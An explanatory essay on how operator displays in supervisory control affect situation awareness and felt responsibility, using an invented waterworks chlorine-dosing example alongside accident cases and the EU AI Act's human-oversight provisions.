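# Designing operator displays that convey consequences and support responsibility

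## What operator displays do and why responsibility can weaken behind them

Operator displays are the screens and panels people use to run machinery they cannot watch directly. They are used to run power stations, chemical plants, electricity grids and drones, and to oversee AI systems. The screens that show the system's state make up its situation display, or situation picture. A good one lets operators read that state correctly and in time. Its design also affects whether operators see the consequences of their decisions as their own doing, because the people those decisions may harm appear on the screen only as a number or a symbol, if they appear at all.

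### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a computer stands between the operator and the process. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describe people who set starting conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it now and then and receive information from it. The computer closes the control loop by reading the sensors, comparing the readings with a target and moving the valves or rudders. Sheridan and Hennessy also include a looser form, in which the computer turns raw data into a processed picture and a brief command into many detailed actions. In both forms, the supervisor sees a figure on a screen that a program has computed from whatever a sensor sent, instead of feeling a valve wheel turn and hearing the water.

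The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. On a quiet shift, nearly all of this is monitoring. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that the result can be a job that is "very boring but very responsible". She also noted that because an automatic controller counteracts disturbances, a slow failure may not show in the controlled variable until it is too late to correct. The display can therefore show the same steady reading for a healthy plant and for a failing one whose controller is still compensating.

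Computers also put time and distance between an action and its effects. A drone pilot can act on people half a world away, and programmers set an automated decision system's rules long before those rules affect anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), such remoteness can reduce the responsibility people feel and interfere with their understanding of what their actions mean. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, an operator may know exactly what a command will do and still feel little responsibility for it.

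### An invented waterworks

A hypothetical waterworks treats 500 cubic metres (500,000 litres) of water an hour and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre to kill germs, so its dosing pump has to deliver 1 kilogram of chlorine an hour. The water then spends two hours in a 1,000-cubic-metre contact tank while the chlorine works, before it goes out to the town.

Suppose the pump begins to deliver only 0.1 kilograms an hour, but the situation display still shows the 1 kilogram that the control system is commanding. The real dose is now 0.2 milligrams a litre instead of 2. (In 1979, a display that showed a command rather than the actual state also misled operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.) If the water moves through the tank without much mixing, nothing changes at the outlet for two hours. During that time, 1,000 cubic metres of poorly disinfected water replaces the good water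 in the tank, and the operator can still close the outlet before anyone drinks it. After that, 500 cubic metres of it reaches the town every hour. Anyone who falls ill may do so days later, out of the operator's sight.

### Situation awareness

Whether the operator uses those two hours depends on situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined in 1995. IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* describes her three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will probably do next.

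At the waterworks, perception means learning that the pump delivers 0.1 kilograms an hour. Comprehension means understanding that the water is getting a tenth of its dose and is not safe to drink. Projection means foreseeing that this water will leave the tank in two hours. The display in the example prevents accurate perception, and skill at the other levels cannot make up for that. An operator who believes that the pump delivers 1 kilogram an hour can reason soundly and still conclude that the water is safe and will stay safe. A better display might show the 0.1 clearly but still not support projection, if nothing on it connects the pump with the time that the water spends in the tank.

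Showing every available measurement on the screen is not a simple solution, because each added figure takes up some of the operator's attention and working memory. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identifies both as critical limits on what operators can take in and interpret.

### Complacency, automation bias, moral disengagement and the moral buffer

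Operators can fail to read an accurate display, or read it and remain indifferent to what it shows. Researchers have separate names for these failures, but people commonly describe both as "over-trusting the machine."

Automation complacency is checking automation less than its reliability warrants. Bainbridge held that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy is to make them keep a log, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a driving study in which a supervision system successfully reminded drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road. The drivers still did not engage in the driving, and they failed to keep the car from hitting an object in its way. An observer could see where their hands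 and eyes were, but not whether they were checking the automation. Infrequent checking is not always complacency, because a person who looks only occasionally at a very dependable machine may be dividing attention sensibly.

Automation bias is following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the automation did not report it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored simple gauges while also doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 made errors of commission, meaning that they followed incorrect automated directives despite contrary evidence they could have checked. This was a low-fidelity laboratory task, so the result does not give a rate for trained crews. Automation bias is easiest to distinguish from complacency in errors of this type,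 because the person lets automated advice outweigh other evidence. When the automation reports nothing and nobody looks further, either label may fit. Some writers also use "automation bias" for too little trust, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, which gives the example of a Therac-25 radiation machine operator who had grown used to cryptic error messages and so missed an overdose. Misplaced distrust needs different remedies from misplaced trust, which is a good reason to keep to the narrower meaning.

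Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways in which people switch off self-blame for harm that they help to cause. On his account, moral standards restrain people because they expect to condemn themselves for breaking them. Disengagement leaves the standards in place and disconnects the condemnation. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, gives the example of a prison guard who assisted at 126 executions by gas. The guard's whole part was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair. He explained that he was not the executioner, and by the end it was "just another job". Bandura sorts the mechanisms by the thing that a person reinterprets:

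- the conduct: moral justification (the harm serves a worthy purpose), euphemistic labelling and advantageous comparison (others do worse)
- one's own part in it: displacement of responsibility onto an authority, and diffusion of responsibility across a group or a chain of small tasks
- the consequences: ignoring, minimising, distorting or disbelieving them
- the victims: dehumanisation, and attribution of blame to them or to circumstances

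Bandura's cases come mostly from war, executions and laboratory punishment, which are very different from an operator overlooking a faulty pump. Some of the mechanisms he lists apply to control rooms more readily than others. Division of labour spreads responsibility among many people in any large plant. Industry also uses euphemisms, such as the nuclear industry's "energetic disassembly" for an explosion, which Bandura cites. He also argues that people harm others more easily when they cannot see the suffering and when the effects are distant in space or time. Both conditions hold for an operator controlling a contact tank that supplies a town. Dehumanisation seems a less likely problem at a waterworks, though the people affected do not appear on the screen.

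Cummings's moral buffer is psychological distance that an artefact or process, such as an interface or an automated recommendation, puts between a person and the harm they decide on. Her medical example is APACHE, a tool that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but she warns that if its recommendations become routine, staff could come to think that the computer, and not they, decided to turn off life support. She illustrates this with a clinician's remark that she wrote herself, not a recorded one. Her distinction between moral buffers and Bandura's moral disengagement is sound, because disengagement happens in a person, while a buffer lies in the surrounding equipment and procedures, which a designer can change. Cummings thinks buffers may lead to disengagement. However, Bandura's evidence on displaced responsibility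 concerns human authorities who accept the blame, so the claim that people also displace responsibility onto software needs separate evidence.

On the same night at the waterworks, an operator who has stopped comparing the pump's command with any measurement, because the pump has run well for years, is complacent. One who has a low chlorine result from the laboratory but leaves the outlet open because the software's advice is still "no action" shows automation bias. One who knows that the dose is low but thinks "the day shift will decide" or "nobody ever got ill from one night" is disengaging. If the display shows the low dose only as a deviation code, with no sign of the town that will drink the water, it is acting as a moral buffer, whatever the operator thinks.

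### Assigned and felt responsibility

An operator's assigned responsibility is what their role or the law makes them answerable for. Felt responsibility is how far the operator regards an outcome as their own doing. A job description can assign responsibility without changing how responsible the operator feels.

Bandura makes a related distinction between duty to one's superiors and accountability for the effects of one's actions. He argues that the functionaries who serve a harmful system best are conscientious about the duty and feel nothing about the effects. In a milder version, an operator at the waterworks might fill in every log on time without ever connecting the logs to drinking water. Bandura also cites evidence that even a strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly when they do not see the harm they inflict.

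Being assigned responsibility or feeling responsible does not settle whether a person is morally responsible, in the sense that makes praise or blame appropriate. Philosophers usually require two conditions for that, and *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies them to people who oversee automated systems. The causal condition requires that the overseer caused the outcome or contributed to it. The epistemic condition requires that the overseer understood enough about it, including how it could have been prevented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) instead pairs knowledge with control, meaning an adequate degree of freedom in acting, and the encyclopedia's entry on computing lists freedom to choose as a separate condition. The difference matters in practice because a person who presses "confirm" on the only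 available option contributes to the outcome without deciding anything.

The entry on the epistemic condition describes a case much like operating a control panel. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Plausibly, John is blameworthy only if he was aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and, on some accounts, an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. If John had ignored a sign above the button or thrown away the instruction booklet unread, he could still be blameworthy because of that earlier failure.

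In the waterworks case, this makes the display's design part of the moral question. The operator knows that he is supplying a town with water but not that the water is poorly disinfected. If the screen shows only the commanded 1 kilogram, his ignorance looks innocent, and the people to question are those who designed or bought the display. If the screen also shows a measured figure and he never looks at it, he loses much of that excuse. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person must be conscious of the relevant belief when acting or whether stored knowledge is enough. That dispute applies to an operator who learned in training years ago why chlorine matters and has not thought about it since.

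Operators can be held responsible even when they don't meet both conditions. Cummings describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the operators lacked training and had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The veto gave them a causal role in the outcome, but ten seconds with a misleading display probably didn't give them the knowledge that responsibility also requires. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers with too little real influence can end up as scapegoats, kept in the loop mainly so that the organisation has someone to blame.

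### Sense of agency

Researchers often use the sense of agency to measure how far people experience an event as their own doing. In *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, Moore (2016) defines it as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. He distinguishes a faint background feeling, which accompanies voluntary movement without reflection, from the explicit judgement that "I did that". The two can differ, as when a person acts alone in a room and something unexpected happens. They may not feel that they caused it but may still judge that they did, because nobody else could have.

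The simplest measure of agency is a rating. A participant presses a key, an outcome follows after a delay, and the participant rates how strongly the action seemed to cause it. Ratings are easy to understand, but participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and people are only dimly aware of their own agency. Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. In a typical task, a key press produces a tone a moment later, and participants estimate when each event occurred. After a voluntary press, the two estimates move closer together, so the interval seems shorter than it was. Experimenters use the size of this shift as a marker of agency. Moore reports that binding also changes with what people believe about the cause of an event, so the marker does not reflect motor control alone.

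Neither measure assesses felt responsibility. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that a loss of agency under automation could amount to a form of moral disengagement, but in the experiments they review, automation lowered the sense of agency in some tasks and raised it in others. Bandura's guard presumably knew that his own hands fastened the straps, but he disowned the death. Key-press tasks also fit supervisory work badly. Moore notes that people judge their action to be a stronger cause when the delay is shorter, and at the waterworks a tank puts two hours between the dose and its arrival in the town. Binding also requires an action, whereas a supervisor's typical lapse is failing to act.

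A strong sense of agency can also be mistaken. Moore's examples include cab drivers in St. Louis who threw dice harder when they needed high numbers, and the many pedestrian-crossing buttons that have no effect on the lights. A "raise dose" button at the waterworks could mislead an operator in the same way if pressing it immediately changed the commanded dose on the display from 1 to 1.2 kilograms while the pump kept delivering 0.1.

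## Setting out the harms, people and actions the display must cover

Before drawing any screens, designers have to decide what operators must be able to learn from the display and what they must be able to do. They can start with a table that has a row for each harm the plant could cause. Each row lists who would be harmed, how soon, what evidence would reveal the harm, what the operator can do, the latest time at which acting would still help, and who has the authority to act. It helps to do this early. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, argues that early choices about what an interface shows become part of procedures and training, and shape for years how an organisation handles responsibility.

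### The waterworks row

The invented waterworks treats 500 cubic metres an hour, or 12,000 a day. If each person in the town uses 150 litres a day, the works serves 12,000,000 ÷ 150 = 80,000 people. This is an upper estimate, because leaks and factories also take some of the water. If they take a fifth of the supply, the number falls to 64,000. Either figure is precise enough for the table, which only has to separate a harm to tens of thousands of people from a harm to a few dozen.

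Suppose the dosing pump fails at 02:00 and poorly disinfected water starts to leave the contact tank at 04:00. The outlet valve takes 10 minutes to close, and the night operator first needs agreement from a duty manager, who may take 20 minutes to reach. The operator therefore has to call the manager by 03:30.

| Harm | Who suffers it | How soon | Evidence | What the operator can do | Latest moment to start | Who has authority |
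|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly disinfected water reaches the town | Up to 80,000 people, infants and hospital patients worst | Exposure from 04:00, illness perhaps days later | Chlorine analyser just after the pump; weight of the chlorine drum | Start the standby pump; stop the inflow and close the outlet | 03:30 for the outlet | Operator for the pump, duty manager for the outlet |
| The town runs out of water | The same people, plus anyone who needs the fire service | Four hours after the outlet closes | Level in the water tower | Restore dosing, treat the water in the tank, reopen the outlet | Two hours after the outlet closes | Duty manager |

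The second row is needed because closing the outlet also does harm. In this example, a water tower can feed the town for four hours, and freshly dosed water needs two hours in the tank, so dosing has to be working again within two hours. An operator who sees only the first row might close the outlet and relax. Starting the standby pump is not enough, because it protects only the water that has not yet passed the pump.

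Filling in the evidence column can lead to changes in the plant as well as the screen. An analyser just after the pump might reveal the fault in 5 minutes, which leaves 85 minutes to spare (120 − 5 − 20 − 10). If the only analyser is at the outlet, the first low reading comes at 04:00 and the valve shuts at 04:30. By then 250 cubic metres have gone to the town, a day's water for almost 1,700 people, and no redesign of the screen could recover that half-hour. The deadlines also need a margin, because some water passes through any real tank faster than average. If the fastest water takes one hour, the operator has to call by 02:30.

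It is easy to leave people out of the column for who suffers the harm. Longo warns that disaster responders may help only the people their system can detect, and so overlook needs that are hard to quantify. Instruments at a waterworks measure chlorine and flow, but none of the readings show infants or hospital patients, so somebody has to add them to the column.

### Three analyses that fill the columns

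In Endsley's goal-directed task analysis, an analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, breaks each goal into smaller ones and lists the decisions these require. The analyst then works out what the operator has to perceive, comprehend and project for each decision. For example, to decide whether the water in the tank is fit to release, the operator needs the measured chlorine, the dose the water requires and the flow. This supplies the evidence column and much of the timing. The weakness is that operators describe goals they already have and faults they have met or can imagine. An operator who has spent twenty years with a screen that shows the commanded dose may not think to ask for a measured one.

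Work domain analysis, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pioneered, describes the plant instead of the operator's tasks. It has several levels:

- purposes: safe water, without interruption
- physical laws: the balances of water and chlorine
- functions: dosing, disinfection, storage
- equipment: the pump, drum, tank and valves

Going down the levels explains how the plant achieves something, and going up explains why a part is there. This helps fill in the column of possible actions, since an engineer who asks how else the works could disinfect its water will find the standby pump and dosing by hand.

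The drum must lose as much chlorine as the water gains, so a scale under the drum gives the operator a cross-check, meaning independent evidence to compare with what the automation reports. The drum should lose 2 kilograms in two hours, but with the faulty pump it loses only 0.2. The fault is also worse than a tenfold drop in dose suggests. If impurities in the raw water use up 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the normal dose of 2 milligrams per litre leaves 1.8 to kill germs, but the faulty dose of 0.2 leaves none.

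Work domain analysis does not begin from known faults, so it can prepare a display for faults that nobody foresaw. Some designers draw such balances directly on the screen. But the analysis does not provide deadlines, and it includes the townspeople only if the analysts set the system boundary wide enough to include them.

Hazard analysis begins with what can go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, which is common in the chemical industry, a team goes through the plant section by section and applies words such as "no", "less", "more" and "reverse" to each flow. "Less chlorine" produces the first row of the table. The team records causes, consequences and existing safeguards, so the study is the best of the three sources for identifying the harm, the people who suffer it and often how quickly it occurs. It is less reliable on safeguards, because a team can enter "operator responds to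 low chlorine" as a protection without checking that the operator would notice and would have the time and authority to close the valve. A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis, partly deals with this by treating commands as possible sources of harm. It considers what follows if a person or a controller gives a command wrongly, too late or not at all, so an outlet left open counts as a hazard in its own right.

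None of these methods reliably fills in the authority column. Longo treats who may authorise what as part of the organisation, along with its training and incident reviews, and an analyst has to look there for it. The written procedure may not be enough, so it helps to also ask the night operator what happens when the duty manager does not answer the phone.

### Checking each row against the conditions for effective oversight

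A row can be complete and still describe a job that nobody could do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a test for this. They wrote about people who oversee high-risk AI systems, but their conditions suit other supervisors as well. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has four things:

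- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone with mere "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Cutting off a town's water is an unattractive option, but a real one.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect.
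- Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A reflexive slam on a stop button can still count as self-controlled.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard to other people's interests. An operator whose bonus depends on uninterrupted supply has a reason to leave the outlet open.

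Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Their definition depends on the words "sufficient" and "fitting", which have no fixed meaning. They defend this vagueness because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different degrees of power and knowledge. The harm table can specify what the definition leaves open. At the waterworks, sufficient causal power means being able to shut the outlet before 04:00, and sufficient knowledge means learning of the low dose early enough to do so.

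A display can contribute more to some of these conditions than to others. Clear readings and explanations mainly improve epistemic access. Operators have causal power only if they have a command that works and permission to use it. Their self-control may depend on the shift pattern, and their intentions on the bonus scheme. Training could help with all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues link sixteen factors, from time pressure to job design, to these conditions, but they offer the links as examples and say that some still need considerable empirical research.

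*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that overseers want these things settled. In four workshops, people with a background in psychology or computer science checked marks that an AI system had given to student answers. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. One of the four needs that emerged was a clear understanding of their role, tasks and responsibilities. These were small groups checking test marks, not crews running a plant, so the workshops are better evidence of what such overseers ask for than of what prevents accidents. Still, the time limit shows how a row can fail. If a wrong mark does its harm when the results come out, and nobody can check all the marks before then, the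 overseer can correct any single mark but cannot catch every wrong one. Selecting the doubtful cases in advance, one of the aids that Sterz and colleagues list, would help more than a clearer layout, if the selection is sound.

### When the operator lacks the means to act

Suppose that a waterworks makes its night operator answerable for water quality but lets only the duty manager operate the outlet valve. It is 03:35, the manager is not answering, and the screen correctly shows the dose, the 80,000 people affected and the 25 minutes left. The operator knows about the harm but lacks the causal power to stop it, and a bigger warning would only make the operator more certain of it.

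The job or the authority has to change, because a display cannot fix such a row. The waterworks could let the operator close the outlet alone whenever the measured dose falls below a set limit, put a second manager on call, or move the responsibility to the manager, who would then need the situation display at home. In the case where the only analyser sits at the outlet, letting the operator act alone removes the 20 minutes on the phone and cuts the bad water that reaches the town from 250 cubic metres to about 83.

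In a narrative review that argues without measuring, Longo describes a general pattern in which operators keep formal responsibility but lose the practical conditions for interrupting the system or disagreeing with it. An experiment by Faas and colleagues, *Don't blame me*, fits this pattern. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. Faas and colleagues conclude that better decision support should come with a real possibility of preventing the outcome.

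When the time is too short for anyone to decide, as it was for the Patriot crews with their ten seconds, people have to exercise control earlier. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes three places where they can do so: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target; limits on where it may operate; and supervision during use. The interface supports supervision, and it matters most when the other limits fail or circumstances change. Similarly, a waterworks could use an interlock that closes the outlet automatically at very low chlorine, which would leave the decision to the engineers who set the limit. The row should then name those engineers, and the operator would check that the interlock works and deal with the water shortage it may cause.

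### Requirements of the EU AI Act

For some AI systems, part of this work is becoming a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* places human oversight among the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duty falls on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues set out the article, the design must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

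- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, including for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Most of this fits the harm table. Understanding and interpretation belong in the evidence column, and overriding and stopping belong in the actions column. But Sterz and colleagues find the list loosely put together. It covers a system's output but doesn't mention its input, although an overseer may need to understand both. A dosing program that receives a false flow reading can still give advice that looks sensible. Stopping the program may not be safe either, since it might leave the pump at its last setting,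 or stop the chlorine altogether while water keeps flowing. The designers have to work out from the rows which state is safe, and for how long.

As Sterz and colleagues point out, the item on automation bias differs from the others because it singles out one psychological tendency among many. It is also weaker than it sounds, because a provider could try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual or a permanent notice on the screen, and an operator who is aware of the bias can still follow wrong advice. A scale under the chlorine drum, with its reading shown next to the program's claim, would help more because the operator could check the claim against the reading.

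Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use such systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must take measures to ensure that they follow a system's instructions, and they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, also lists duties to monitor the system, to look after data quality, and to inform others and suspend use in case of risk. Authority matters most here, because a waterworks that used a high-risk dosing system and left its night operator unable to act on what the system showed would have trouble meeting Article 26, however good the provider's display was. Neither article helps much with fitting intentions, since the Act regulates conduct rather than intentions.

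### Dates of application

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure such as water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that fall under the product safety laws in Annex I.

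The Omnibus also changed which systems count as safety components. AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance or convenience, is not one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Dosing software marketed as a way to save chlorine would seem to qualify if a fault in it could cause the harm in the first row of the harm table. A pump controller that is not an AI system is outside the Act.

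For AI in products, sectoral rules may replace some of the Act's requirements. The Commission can limit how far Article 14 applies where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding ones to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A model counts as on the market once its first unit goes on sale, so a private water company could buy a dosing system in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14, provided that the model was on sale before December 2027 and had not changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

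## Showing the actual state of the system

The harm table lists the evidence operators need, and the next step is to display it in a form they can use. Operators can be misled about the state of a system even when the control room has nearly every necessary measurement. Official investigations of three accidents describe a light that showed a command instead of a measurement, two related flows displayed on separate screens, and an altitude reading with no indication of whether it was rising or falling.

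### Measured state instead of commanded state

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed whether the valve's solenoid, the electromagnet that operates it, had power, but not whether the valve was open. The light went out when the control system commanded the valve to close, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes before anyone shut off the line, and part of the core melted.

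The operators also used the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, to judge how much water the system held. That level was high, so they cut back the emergency water supply. But steam forming in the reactor was keeping the pressuriser full, and the plant had no instrument that measured the water around the core. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that other clues had been available in the control room. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, though the operators attributed the heat to an existing leak, and the gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main panel.

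In both cases the operators read one quantity as if it were another. Designers can make this less likely by measuring as close as possible to the thing that matters. For the waterworks pump, they could show the command, the pump's speed, the flow of chlorine or the chlorine in the water. A pump with air in its line can spin at full speed and deliver nothing, so its speed is better evidence than the command but worse than the flow. The command still belongs on the screen, labelled and next to the measurement, because an operator who sees only a flow of 0.1 kilograms an hour cannot tell whether the pump has failed or a colleague has turned it down.

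### Related quantities side by side

In March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a distillation tower and pumped liquid into it for about three hours while almost none flowed out. The tower, about 52 metres tall, overfilled. The escaping liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The tower's level instrument could measure only about the bottom 2.7 metres. Shortly before the release, it showed a level of about 2.4 metres, slowly falling. The US Chemical Safety Board later calculated that the actual level was about 48 metres.

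The flow readings could have shown that the level reading was false, because liquid that enters and does not leave must accumulate. But the Chemical Safety Board found that the control system showed the flow into the unit and the flow out on separate screens, and did not calculate how much liquid the tower held. To notice the imbalance, an operator had to remember one number while looking for the other.

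Operators in modern control rooms still work this way. In *Australian Research in Power Systems Transition (AR-PST) Topic 3 Stage 5*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of two operators from the Australian Energy Market Operator during three training scenarios of about an hour each. Each operator had seven screens. While investigating one alarm for two and a half minutes, one operator used four applications in ten windows and switched between them 14 times, about once every 11 seconds. The other used a different mix of windows in the same period. Goodwin and colleagues recommend grouping the windows that a task usually needs into one view. Their study is stronger evidence of the problem than of the remedy, since they observed only two people and did not test a grouped view.

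Putting two numbers side by side helps little if the operator still has to convert one of them. If the waterworks display gives the command in kilograms per hour and the measured dose in milligrams per litre, the operator has to multiply the dose by the flow of water before comparing the two. The display should do that conversion and show both figures in the same unit and on the same scale.

### Rates of change and limits

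On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The large screens in the ship's command centre showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small separate readout that did not indicate whether it was rising or falling, so someone had to compare successive readings within a few minutes.

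The Navy's investigation found that the equipment had worked as designed, and attributed the false reports largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. An upward arrow on the large screens might not have overcome that expectation, but it would have shown everyone the contrary evidence instead of leaving one person to work it out by mental arithmetic.

The engineer Jamie Errington writes in *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (Chemical Processing, 2006) that people are bad at estimating a trend from remembered digital readings. The displays he describes therefore plot critical variables continuously. A plot is more useful with a limit drawn on it, because the distance to the limit divided by the rate of change gives the time left before the variable reaches it.

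The limit should mark the last point at which the operator can still prevent a shortage. Suppose the waterworks has closed its outlet and the town is drawing on its water tower, which holds 2,000 cubic metres, enough for four hours. Newly dosed water must spend two hours in the contact tank, so the mark belongs at 1,000 cubic metres rather than at zero. If dosing is not working again when the level reaches the mark, the town will run out of safe water whatever the operator does next. The mark also has to move with demand. If the town draws 750 cubic metres an hour at breakfast time, the mark rises to 1,500, and a full tower reaches it in 40 minutes instead of two hours.

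At Texas City, the level instrument covered only part of the tower's height, so a reading near the top of its range could mean almost any greater depth. A display can make this limit obvious by drawing the measurable part as a short section of the full tower.

### Marks for stale, failed and calculated readings

An outdated measurement can mislead operators as badly as a displayed command. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) recounts a case from a chemical plant where a process upset overloaded the control computer and the screens stopped updating. Unaware of this, the operators moved valves fully open or fully closed while they waited for the readings to respond. This worsened the upset and eventually caused an emergency shutdown.

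The commission's guidance suggests showing the date and time as a sign that a screen is working. A clock can keep running after the data behind the other figures have stopped arriving, however, so it is safer to also show the age of each reading, or to grey it out once it is too old. The guidance asks for several other marks:

- a distinct change in the display when a sensor fails, so that nobody takes its last value for a real one
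- a label that tells operators whether a reading is valid, invalid, unvalidated (the system had no means of checking it) or an estimate
- a visible difference between figures that a person typed in, figures that a sensor measured and figures that the computer calculated from other sensors

Operators should also be able to see the individual sensor readings behind a combined figure. If one chlorine analyser correctly reads 0.2 milligrams per litre and a second is stuck at 2, their average is 1.1, which is far from the true level and doesn't reveal the fault. The guidance therefore warns against averaging readings from a failed instrument with those from working ones.

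Experienced crews find many bad readings without such marks, though it takes them time. In a study at the Halden Reactor Project, a Norwegian research centre, two nuclear crews each went through five simulated scenarios, four of them with missing or incorrect readings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that the crews noticed the problem in most scenarios. Typically, someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then compared it with other indicators. Sometimes they opened a valve to see whether the reading changed as it should. They missed failures when they were absorbed in the details of a procedure or another part of the accident. They reported trusting the interface less when information was wrong than when it was missing. The results are only qualitative because the study had just two crews, but they support replacing a known bad value with a visible gap.

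### The chlorine balance in one graphic

At the waterworks, a single graphic can apply most of these principles to the dosing pump. It has three bars on the same scale, in kilograms of chlorine an hour. The first shows the commanded rate, which is 1. The second shows how much chlorine is leaving the drum, calculated from the drum's falling weight. With the faulty pump, this is 0.1. The third shows how much is reaching the water, calculated by multiplying the reading from an analyser just after the pump by the flow. With the faulty pump, this is 0.2 grams per cubic metre × 500 cubic metres an hour = 100 grams an hour, or 0.1 kilograms.

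A line joins the tops of the bars. It is level when dosing works. With the faulty pump, it drops steeply between the first bar and the second, and the operator can see the gap without calculating anything. Other faults produce other shapes:

| Commanded | Leaving the drum | Reaching the water | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Dosing works |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The pump is delivering too little, or the drum is nearly empty |
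| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Chlorine is leaking on the way, or the analyser has failed |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | The scale under the drum has probably failed |

A leak would release up to 0.9 kilograms of chlorine an hour into the pump room, where it could poison the staff. The operator cannot tell a leak from a failed analyser by looking at the bars, and needs a gas detector or a hand-held water test to find out which it is.

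The graphic also depends on the scale's precision. With the faulty pump, the gap between the drum's expected and actual weight grows by 0.9 kilograms an hour. If each weighing can be wrong by 0.1 kilograms either way, two weighings can differ by 0.2 kilograms through error alone. The gap exceeds that after 0.2 ÷ 0.9 hours, or about 13 minutes. If the pump fails at 02:00, the bar could show the fault by 02:14, long before the 03:30 deadline for calling the duty manager.

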